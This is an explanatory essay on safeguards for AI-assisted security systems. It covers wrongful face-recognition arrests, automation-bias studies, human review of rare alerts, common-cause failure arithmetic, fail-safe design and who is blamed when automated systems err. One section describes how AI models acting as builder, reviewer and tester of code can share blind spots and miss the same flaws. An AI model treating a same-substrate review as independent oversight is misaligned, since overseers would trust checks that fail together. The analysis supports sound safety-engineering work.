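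Such a check cleared Alain Vizcay Osorio, but only after police in Florence, Kentucky, jailed him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio points out in his lawsuit that the department's own policy treats a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The policy already required a better investigation than the police carried out, so a written rule is evidently not enough to ensure one.

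If police skip checks, an innocent person can spend months in jail. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a woman was jailed for six months, allegedly because police in North Dakota treated a match as sufficient grounds for arrest. Police may also act on a match made by another organisation. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) describes the arrest of Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, after a casino's system matched his face. An officer who relies on such a match may know little about the picture, gallery or threshold used to make it.

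### Experiments on automation bias

Dillon's lawyers accuse the officers of building a case to confirm the match instead of testing it. Psychologists call this kind of behaviour automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or without looking for any. Court cases cannot show how common it is, because people sue over matches that officers wrongly accepted and not over those they rejected. Experiments can compare how often people make each decision.

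In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation, attributed either to a human analyst or to an AI, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short introduction to a new system could therefore leave reviewers more trusting than no training would, though the participants were members of the public, not trained operators.

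Wrong AI advice can mislead even professionals trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six medical cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half the doctors could consult correct AI advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers put errors in the advice on three of the cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, although all the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small, and a doctor working through a case has more time than a guard looking at an alert.

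The effort needed to reject an AI's suggestion also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark it. If cancelling an alert requires a written explanation and confirming it takes one click, a security company can expect its operators to confirm more false alerts. The study also found that participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

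Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Volunteers were more likely to judge that the faces belonged to the same person when told that a computer or another human had already done so. An officer who compares two photographs after the software reports a match is in the same position, and replacing the software's judgement with a colleague's would not make the officer's comparison independent.

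### What review does when threats are rare

Suppose a reviewer of the invented system wrongly confirms 5% of the 1,000 false alarms and rightly confirms 90% of the 10 threats. Police or guards then carry out 50 wrong interventions and 9 right ones. Other reviewers would produce different results:

| Reviewer | Wrong interventions | Right interventions | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
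| Confirms 50% of false alarms and every threat | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Confirms 5% of false alarms and 90% of threats | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| Confirms 1% of false alarms and 90% of threats | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| Confirms 1% of false alarms and 50% of threats | 10 | 5 | 33% |

The reviewer who confirms 5% of false alarms prevents 950 wrong interventions but misses one threat. That is an excellent tradeoff for a rule that cuts laptops off from the network. If each intervention sends armed officers to a school, 50 wrong ones are still far too many, and the officers should know that a confirmed alert is more likely to be false than real.

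The 90% figure may also be too high. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. About 1% of the invented system's alerts are real, so a reviewer who did well in a training course full of threats might confirm only 7 of the 10 real alerts.

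Because real threats are rare, reviewers tend to dismiss alerts, while automation bias makes them more likely to accept them. These two tendencies do not reliably cancel out. A reviewer may accept an alert with a score of 0.98 without checking it, and dismiss a real threat that scored 0.91 because the last hundred alerts with that score were false.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

The best-known argument for human review is Stanislav Petrov's handling of a Soviet missile warning. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors, who would advise on a response, whether the attack was real, and he reported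 a false alarm.

The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. The system contained no learned model, but a learned model could make the same kind of error, because the reflected sunlight resembled a launch.

Petrov knew several things that the system did not take into account. He told David Hoffman, for a 1999 Washington Post article, that he had learned to expect an American attack to involve far more than five missiles, because a small first strike would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and did not fully trust it. Independent ground radars had detected nothing, although this was weak evidence at first because missiles from the United States would have stayed below the radars' horizon for much of their flight. Officers at NORAD had used the same kind of cross-check in 1979.

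He also had the other conditions for useful review. He had only a few minutes to decide, but there was just one alarm to consider. His superiors relied on his judgement, and he could telephone them directly.

Petrov later put his odds of being right at about even, so his success does not show that a careful officer would always be right. If an attacker had launched five missiles to deceive the warning system, the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack. He also believed that some of his colleagues, career soldiers trained to follow orders, would have reported the launch as genuine. People remember the case partly because his decision was correct.

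The case is still harder to apply to a reviewer who sees hundreds of alerts a day. Petrov could ask whether the alarm made sense because alarms were rare and he had a clear idea of what an attack would look like. A reviewer with 28 seconds to check each picture of a possible gun cannot phone the school every time. Spending 15 minutes on each of the invented system's 1,010 alerts would take about 250 hours of work a day.

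Kenwood suggests a way to recover some of Petrov's advantages. The schools received thousands of alerts in about two years, or somewhere between 3 and 14 a day. Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, so it must have handled at least 25 times as many. The company's staff let the Kenwood image through, but the district's safety staff, who had far fewer alerts to handle, rejected it within two minutes. One case cannot prove that the lighter load explains the different decisions, but it is a good reason to reserve the slowest and best-informed review for the few alerts that could send armed people somewhere.

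### Making review more reliable

A system can have the reviewer look at the picture and record a judgement before it shows the model's confidence score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared designs of this sort with ones that displayed the AI's advice and an explanation. People relied less on wrong advice when they had to think first, but they disliked the designs that helped most. A manager who chooses review software based on staff preference may therefore choose a less effective one.

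Hiding the score removes only part of the model's influence, because reviewers can still infer from an alert's presence in the queue that the model flagged it. Mixing in some pictures that the model scored as harmless weakens that signal and gives reviewers a chance to find missed threats. They still cannot find a threat that no camera recorded, as happened at Antioch.

Planted test alerts help with rare threats. Airport scanners insert images of imaginary weapons into pictures of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and their responses show whether they are still paying attention. At a school, the software has to recognise the test and stop it as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anyone calls the police. If the alert goes to 15 phones at the same time as the reviewer, a planted gun alert could cause the incident that the test is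 meant to prevent.

Without planted alerts, managers can hardly measure how well reviewers recognise threats. A reviewer who confirms 9 out of 10 real threats might have a true confirmation rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 100 planted threats and 90 confirmed, the likely range is roughly 84% to 96%. It is easier to measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm false alarms, because false alarms are common.

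Managers should keep these two rates separate, because a bonus for overall accuracy could reward a reviewer who never stops an attack over one who does. In the invented system, a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time. A reviewer who wrongly confirmed 5% of false alarms and rightly confirmed 90% of threats would be right only 95% of the time.

A cancellation should reach everyone who received the alert and appear in the same place as the alert. If the link in the principal's text message had opened a video with "cancelled" written across it, zooming in on the student's hand would not have hidden the reviewers' decision. The system could also send an alert only to the reviewers until one of them confirms it. At Kenwood, that would have prevented the call to the officer. If the gun is real, however, waiting for confirmation could leave people in the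 building without a warning for two minutes, even if a shooting has started.

A safer arrangement is to warn the school at once but have the police dispatcher check the alert's current status before sending officers. Staff who have seen a gun themselves must still be able to call the police without waiting for anyone. The dispatcher should therefore ask whether the caller saw a weapon or only a picture from the detector. If the status is unavailable, officers should still go, but the dispatcher should tell them that software flagged an object and nobody has confirmed it is a gun.

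## How errors combine and how design limits the damage

Serious harm often takes more than one error. At Kenwood, the detector flagged a bag of Doritos and the principal then missed the cancellation. Neither error alone would have brought armed police. Safeguards work when one catches what another misses, so a designer needs to know how likely they are to fail together.

### Reason's Swiss cheese model

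Reason compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

For example, a malicious email attachment may have to get past a mail filter, a malware detector and an analyst. It gets through if the filter's list is out of date, the detector has an exemption for the program's name, and the analyst is dealing with another alert. The exemption may have been there for years before the few minutes when the analyst is distracted.

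*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Nuclear engineers already used successive barriers, a practice they call defence in depth. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, later suggested the cheese image, and Reason published the familiar drawing for doctors in 2000.

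Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent. Her criticism applies more to the drawing than to Reason's theory. A 1993 version, which Larouzee and Le Coze reproduce, has a separate arrow from management decisions directly to the defences. In that version, a single budget cut could weaken the mail filter, the detector and the analysts' shift at once. The simpler drawing of 2000 omits this arrow.

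Larouzee and Le Coze defend the simple version because people from different professions can use it to discuss an accident, but those people may not all understand it in the same way. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) surveyed 85 healthcare safety professionals who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole but only 32% chose adding a slice, although both answers fit the model. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

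### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. Out of 1,000 errors, 100 get past the first check and 10 of those also get past the second.

The result is worse if the checks share a weakness. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once for the same reason. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta factor, which Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines as the fraction of an item's failures that have a common cause.

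With a beta factor of 30%, each check still misses 100 of the 1,000 errors. It misses 30 of them for the shared reason, so the other check misses the same 30. The remaining 70 misses have separate causes, and the other check catches all but about 5 of those errors. Both checks therefore miss about 35 errors, not 10. As a formula:

share missed by both = beta × miss rate + ((1 − beta) × miss rate)²

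0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 = 3.49%

The same method shows how much other designs would help:

| Design, with each check missing 10% of errors | Share of errors missed by all checks |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 1% |
| Two checks, 30% of misses shared | 3.49% |
| Three checks, 30% of misses shared | 3.03% |
| Two checks, 10% of misses shared | 1.81% |

A third check of the same kind hardly helps, because it also misses the 30 errors with the shared cause. Making the two existing checks less alike helps much more. The formula understates this benefit because it holds each check's total miss rate at 10%, a weakness Rausand points out. If engineers remove 20 of the 30 shared misses, each check misses 8% of errors and about 1.5% get past both.

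Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed too. Coupling factors are similarities between the items, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. In one of Rausand's examples, two pressure sensors fail to detect high pressure because someone miscalibrated both. Two security cameras would have the same problem if one technician set both to the wrong sensitivity. CrowdStrike's validator was coupled to the rules it checked because both relied on the same faulty definition file.

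The 30% in this example is assumed, and it is high for physical equipment. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives beta factors of 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process their signals. These ranges may not suit software, because identical copies of a program contain the same bugs. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) stresses the need to identify the software attributes that could make redundant components fail together.

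The formula also assumes that a shared cause defeats every check or none. Cloudflare's oversized file made two proxies fail in different ways. One crashed, and the other scored everyone as a bot. Counting only crashes would have made the second proxy look like a working backup.

### One model as builder, reviewer and tester

Similarity between checks is a particular concern when AI writes a security system's code. Suppose a camera company asks a model to write a program that deletes duplicate footage, and the program treats two recordings with the same local time as duplicates. When the clocks go back in autumn, one hour occurs twice, so the program deletes an hour of real footage. A second copy of the model reviews the code and misses the error. A third writes tests only for ordinary days, so the tests miss it too.

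*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) develops this argument for AI that writes software, defends it and looks for ways to break it. The three roles may share training data, a model family, a training method, a vendor and tools. Ghanem calls this shared base a generative substrate. A model that tends to produce a certain flaw may also tend to treat it as normal, and so fail to report it or test for it.

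Ghanem's formal model needs only two chances for each task: b, that the builder writes a flaw, and t, that the checker misses the flaw if there is one. Averaged over all tasks:

share of tasks with an undetected flaw = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for the builder tend to be hard for the checker too. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, with b and t both at 5%, and 10% are hard, with both at 55%. Each averages 10%, so multiplying the averages predicts undetected flaws in 1% of tasks. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, and the covariance is the difference of 2.25 percentage points.

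Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio, ρ (rho), which divides the observed rate of undetected flaws by the rate expected under independence. In the example, ρ is 3.25 because the checker misses 32.5% of the builder's own flaws but 10% of flaws that researchers plant evenly across the tasks. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a lower ratio is possible if the checker is especially good at the tasks the builder finds hard. That possibility is the best reason to choose a checker that works differently.

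People also make correlated errors. Ghanem cites an experiment by John Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In a 2026 repetition with AI coding agents, errors again clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from roughly 387 to 131. In another 2026 study, a vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

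These studies compare programs with one another, not a builder with its reviewer and tester. Ghanem states that nobody has yet directly measured joint failure across all three roles, and presents such failure as a hypothesis. Finding ρ indistinguishable from 1 for roles that share a substrate would refute the hypothesis.

Ghanem's framework gives no credit to a learned checker that shares the builder's substrate, which goes further than this evidence supports. Sun and colleagues found that models can often spot bugs they have just written when asked. Such a review is useful as long as nobody counts it as independent.

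Buying the reviewer from another vendor may not be enough, because vendors train on much of the same public code. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet the usual standard of independence, with separate staff, management and money, while both use the same model. Tools that work by fixed rules differ more clearly, since a program that stops on any attempt to read past the end of a list does not rely on a language model's picture of normal code. But it would not detect the missing hour of footage, because deleting a duplicate breaks no rule about memory. Someone who knows what the cameras are for has to decide how the software should handle footage when the clocks change.

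### When to fail open and when to fail closed

Designers have to decide in advance what the system will do when every check fails. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion for letting a machine act alone, because it "converts an error into a cost". Reversibility also helps designers choose between failing open and failing closed.

If the malware filter on a hospital network crashes and fails closed, files stop moving, and a doctor in the emergency department cannot see a patient's blood results. If it fails open, malware may get in. Staff can usually rebuild infected computers from backups, but they cannot reverse a death caused by a missing result, so this case favours failing open.

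But malware can also stop a hospital from treating patients. Borja and Ramana, of the University of British Columbia, note that the WannaCry attack crippled Britain's National Health Service through a flaw in machines that lacked the latest patch. A hospital also cannot get stolen records back. It can reduce both dangers by letting results from its own laboratory through unfiltered, holding outside attachments until the filter works again, and having doctors telephone about anything urgent.

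The filter's ordinary responses should be reversible too. It can move a suspicious file to a locked folder instead of deleting it, so that staff can restore it after a false alarm. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) accept a greater risk in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture*, their design for software that defends NATO's military networks. They acknowledge that the software may break a friendly computer or destroy important data, and weigh this against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the software did nothing. Nobody may be available to approve the action on a battlefield with no working communications, but a hospital normally has someone who can.

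A door controlled by face matching is an easier case. If a fire cuts the power, the door should let people out, because dying in the smoke is worse than a theft. A mechanical handle on the inside lets them leave while the outside stays locked. If the door has to let people through in both directions, an intruder may set off the fire alarm to get in, so the owner should send a guard to the door whenever the alarm sounds.

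The choice is harder for a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, since the escape of a virus may be as irreversible as a death in a fire. Designers can avoid this choice by separating the people from the hazard, so that the staff exits open in a fire while the sealed sample cabinets stay locked.

In a missile-warning system, either a missed attack or a false alarm could lead to the destruction of cities. A system that stays silent when it breaks fails open, because it treats a real attack as harmless. One that reports an attack whenever it breaks fails closed, and if it could launch missiles by itself, a broken part could start a nuclear war.

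Borja and Ramana describe how a faulty computer chip nearly led US officers to believe such a false alarm. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at a US Strategic Air Command post began to show incoming Soviet missiles, which would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. Bomber pilots received orders to start their engines, and crews prepared land-based missiles for launch. Officers then noticed that the number of missiles on the screen was changing erratically, with no clear pattern of attack, and they called off the alert.

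The officers could tell the pilots to switch their engines off again, but nobody could have recalled a launched missile. A government that waits may lose some of its weapons, but it can still launch those that survive. A failed warning system should therefore report its fault and allow only reversible steps.

Supporters of launching on warning reply that the threat of certain retaliation deters an attack. If an enemy knew that blinding the warning system would delay the response, it might try to do so. Borja and Ramana nevertheless favour safety over readiness, and suggest storing warheads separately from missiles. That would allow more time after a false alarm, but it would also slow the response to a real attack, so the case for separate storage depends on how many weapons would survive until they could be launched.

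### Perrow and Sagan against the high-reliability theorists

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. He considers systems especially dangerous when they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, so people have little time to work out what is happening.

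A safety feature can itself cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, which partly melted the core. Security software carries a similar risk. The machines that crashed in July 2024 would not have crashed that day without Falcon, though they would have been more exposed to attackers.

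After the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to security guards. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) explains why adding guards at nuclear sites may reduce security. An extra guard may be working for the attackers, and one traitor can defeat the others. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has about a 10% chance. Guards may also work less carefully because they rely on their colleagues, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

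Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas in a computer simulation of a simple security system and reports support for two of the three. Adding guards could make the system less secure because of shared failures, and shirking made it less efficient. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guard forces behave this way. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan's arguments call for careful thought about the size of a guard force but do not rule out a substantial benefit from enlarging it.

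High-reliability theorists studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow expected. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) examined flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets under severe time pressure, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. They accepted that experience supports the idea of "normal" accidents, which makes long periods of safe operation more interesting. If organisation and training can keep a carrier's flight deck safe, complexity alone does not determine whether a system will fail.

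Reason writes that in such organisations, experts on the spot take over from the usual chain of command in an emergency. Crews rehearse familiar failures, try to imagine new ones, and treat a small failure as a sign of a wider problem. A security company could likewise practise withdrawing a bad update at night while its own login page is down.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that these successes refute Perrow. They argue that the organisations had neither of Perrow's two dangerous properties. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. Even so, the accident rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other dangerous activities.

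Rochlin and colleagues describe carriers differently, as so complex that no one can know every task needed for safe flight. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a crew can understand each machine well without any one member knowing the whole operation. But the research has a narrower base than its name suggests. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations, and that these parts did not necessarily represent the whole.

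Good habits can also disappear quickly. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes how the submarine USS Greeneville went from high to low reliability within hours, as crew members failed to question their commanding officer. A company cannot assume that a review team that has challenged bad decisions in the past will continue to do so.

Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. In their view, Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding spare parts or extra checks). Engineers can often remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling instead. They can also limit harm without predicting its cause. Lifeboats, for example, help whatever the reason a ship sinks.

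Their answer is the most useful for AI-controlled security systems, because it gives designers something to do before they add another check. For example, rolling out Cloudflare's feature files in stages would loosen the coupling between one bad file and the whole network. It would add a little complexity, but far less than a second bot filter would. It is difficult to test whether serious accidents would still be inevitable after many such changes, because a long period without one fits both Perrow's theory and his critics'.

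### Matching safeguards to errors

No safeguard covers every source of error, so an owner needs to know what each one leaves uncovered:

| Source of error | Safeguard aimed at it | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A record of where each entry came from, with an expiry date | A false entry that someone recorded and renewed in good faith |
| Software | Tests that use every field, followed by a staged rollout | A fault that leaves machines running but makes them ignore a threat |
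| Tampering | Signed updates, limited access and a second person's approval | An intruder who controls the signing process and both accounts |
| Maintenance | Agreed repair times and regular tests of the whole system | A new kind of threat that the tests do not include |
| Review | A judgement made before seeing the score, and a cancellation that reaches everyone | A threat that never raised an alert |

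Some safeguards fill gaps left by others. A monthly test with a dummy weapon can reveal a dead camera, which a reviewer who sees only alerts would never notice. A staged rollout can stop a malicious update as well as a faulty one, if staff can detect what the malicious code does on the first group of machines.

The safeguards may still share a weakness. If one administrator's account can edit the watchlist, publish updates, close repair requests and cancel alerts, an intruder who steals its password can defeat most of the safeguards in the table. A quick way to find such an account is to check who or what each safeguard in the middle column depends on.

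*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, arranges safeguards by the phase of an AI system's life in which they apply: design, development, deployment or operation. Eleven of its 15 families of controls, including access control, data provenance and supply chain security, appear in all four phases, so checking data once, before training, is not enough. The guide also includes decommissioning, which owners easily forget when they buy a system.

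RAND's guide focuses on adversaries and ranks controls using published lists of threats and vulnerabilities. Several of its controls, such as testing, logging and change management, would also catch honest errors. But its table has no separate row for repair budgets or human review, although a broken camera or a missed cancellation can do harm without an attacker.

RAND deliberately repeats controls because a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system. Under the beta-factor model, this repetition helps less the more the controls have in common. For example, four access checks that rely on the same password database will all fail if someone steals it.

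## Who is responsible when a person's mistake passes through a machine

When several safeguards fail at once and someone gets hurt, investigators have to decide who is responsible. Investigators who set out to find a careless person will usually find one. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions in an investigator's model of accidents directly affect the results.

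### The person view and the system view

In the person view, accidents happen because individuals are careless, forgetful or undisciplined, and the remedy is training and punishment. The domino model of the 1930s puts "fault of the person" second in a row of five falling dominoes that ends in an injury. The view is popular partly because, as Reason remarks, blaming a person is more satisfying than blaming an institution. Its remedy is also quick, since a school can retrain a principal in an afternoon but may need a year to replace its alert software.

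In the system view, error is a symptom of design, workload and incentives. Its best-known advocates are Reason, Leveson and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia. Dekker holds that an inquiry should start with "human error" rather than end with it. Leveson treats an accident as a loss of control. In her model, lawmakers, managers and engineers all set limits on the work below them, and the investigator asks why those limits failed.

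The argument for the system view has four premises:

1. Everyone makes errors, including careful and experienced people.
2. Working conditions produce many of these errors, so another person in the same position would often have made the same one.
3. Conditions are easier to change than people.
4. What people did usually made sense to them, given what they knew and what they were trying to achieve.

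If all four are true, an inquiry that stops at the operator's error leaves the conditions in place, and somebody else will repeat the error.

Brain research supports the claim that everyone errs. *Errors and Action Monitoring* describes errors as part of normal brain function and concludes that designers should build systems that can tolerate them. The claim about conditions fits the B-17 case, where Chapanis stopped the landing-gear errors by changing the levers rather than the pilots. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* also reports a finding that fits this claim, that accidents in different industries have similar causes.

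Working conditions can be harder to change than people, because replacing a control room costs far more than replacing an operator. But the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, as quoted in Aerossurance's *James Reason's 12 Principles of Error Management*, does not consider human-factors training sufficient on its own to minimise maintenance error.

The claim that people's actions made sense to them helps investigators but proves little about blame. The officials who warned Patriot users about "very long run times" had a plan that made sense to them, yet they fell short of reasonable care. The four premises support a conclusion about prevention but do not show that nobody deserves blame.

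### When everybody has an excuse

The main objection to the system view is that it can excuse negligence and leave nobody answerable. Suppose a principal misses a cancelled alert and blames the message format. The engineer who chose the format blames a deadline, the manager who set the deadline blames a competitor, and all of them are telling the truth. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. The student whom police held at gunpoint gets an explanation, but nobody takes responsibility. People who expect every error to be excused may also take less care.

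Supporters of the system view reply that an organisation needs a just culture, which Reason defines as a shared understanding of where the line runs between blameless and blameworthy acts. A widely used version, developed by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, treats slips, risky habits and recklessness differently:

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An administrator types a threshold of 0.09 instead of 0.90 | Support the administrator and make the software question unlikely values |
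| Risky habit | Guards confirm alerts without opening the picture, because the queue is long and nothing has gone wrong so far | Coach the guards and shorten the queue |
| Recklessness | An engineer sees an update crash test machines and releases it anyway to meet a deadline | Discipline the engineer |

The response to a mistake should depend on the person's conduct, not on the result, though few organisations apply this consistently after a bad outcome. If two guards confirm alerts without looking at them and only one of the alerts leads to an arrest, both guards need the same coaching.

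Investigators often judge a person's mistake by asking whether colleagues with the same training would have done the same thing. This test works for an unusual act, but it clears everyone when a whole team has the same bad habit. In that case, the next person to examine is the supervisor who knew about the habit and tolerated it.

Dekker has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where they draw it. A manager who calls a guard reckless may be deflecting blame from the staffing cut that made the queue so long. Just culture therefore answers the objection about negligence only if an independent person applies it to managers as well as guards.

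### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest operator of an automated system takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. Their instruments wrongly indicated too much water, so the operators switched off the emergency pumps.

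Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks of the accident. It later emerged that the blocked equipment had caused trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running, and that the workers had orders to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The control room operators' errors were real and made the accident worse. But the newspapers used "human error" to mean only those errors, although people had also designed the instruments and postponed the repairs.

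Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's cases, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but the ones on this aircraft had not yet been replaced.

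French courts later considered whether Airbus and Air France were responsible for the crash. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies because it found imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and said that they should have dealt with the icing and the inadequate pilot training sooner, as Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and the two fines together amount to less than €2,000 for each person who died. Legal proceedings are expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

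The verdict is compatible with Elish's view, which is that crumple zones form in the immediate aftermath of a widely reported accident. It shows that blame can move when investigators have years to work. Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame from the start. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The overdoses became public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned.

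In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault because she neglected the task she was paid to do, but the people who had disabled the braking were not charged. Elish chose her examples to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed in this way.

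### The guard and the executive

Suppose a guard has 28 seconds to judge a picture of a possible gun, with only the picture to go on, and confirms the alert. Police then point their guns at a student holding an umbrella. The guard made the last human decision, so the first news report will probably name the guard. But the guard could not change the camera angle, take more time or telephone the school. If the employer dismisses the guard and changes nothing else, the guard is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

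The concept does not excuse every operator who follows a wrong alert. If the guard had a live view of the student and ten minutes to use it, failing to look was careless. If his lawyers' account is accurate, the officers who arrested Robert Dillon were in the same position, because they had contrary evidence and time to check it. Blame should depend on how much control a person had, and an operator's control depends on having enough time, information and authority to review an alert properly, and a way to pass the decision on.

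Suppose an executive cancels the repair budget for a site's 100 cameras. Each camera fails on average once a year, failures are random, and repairs used to take two days. A year later, about 63 cameras are dead, compared with an average of fewer than one at any time before the cut. An attacker then walks in past a dead camera.

The executive was not on site and touched no equipment, so an inquiry that takes the person view might never examine the executive's decision. An inquiry that takes the system view would examine it, but would also find excuses for it, such as falling revenue or a demand from the board. These excuses are weaker than the guard's, because the executive had months to decide, could have asked for the expected number of failures and had the authority to choose differently. Under just culture, an executive who never asked for that number was at least negligent, and one who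 hid it from the board was reckless.

Proving that the cut made a difference is harder. A court can estimate the chance that the camera would otherwise have worked:

chance that the cut explains the dead camera = 1 − (share dead before the cut ÷ share dead after it)

Here it is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 63, or about 99%. But a working camera might still have missed the weapon, and guards might have arrived too late. Airbus and Air France were acquitted in 2023 on similar grounds, because carelessness was proven but not that it caused the harm. The guard's error is easier to link to the harm, because the police came when the guard confirmed the alert. Rules that require certainty about the cause therefore tend to favour the person furthest from the accident, even when that person had the most control.

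### What the EU AI Act requires

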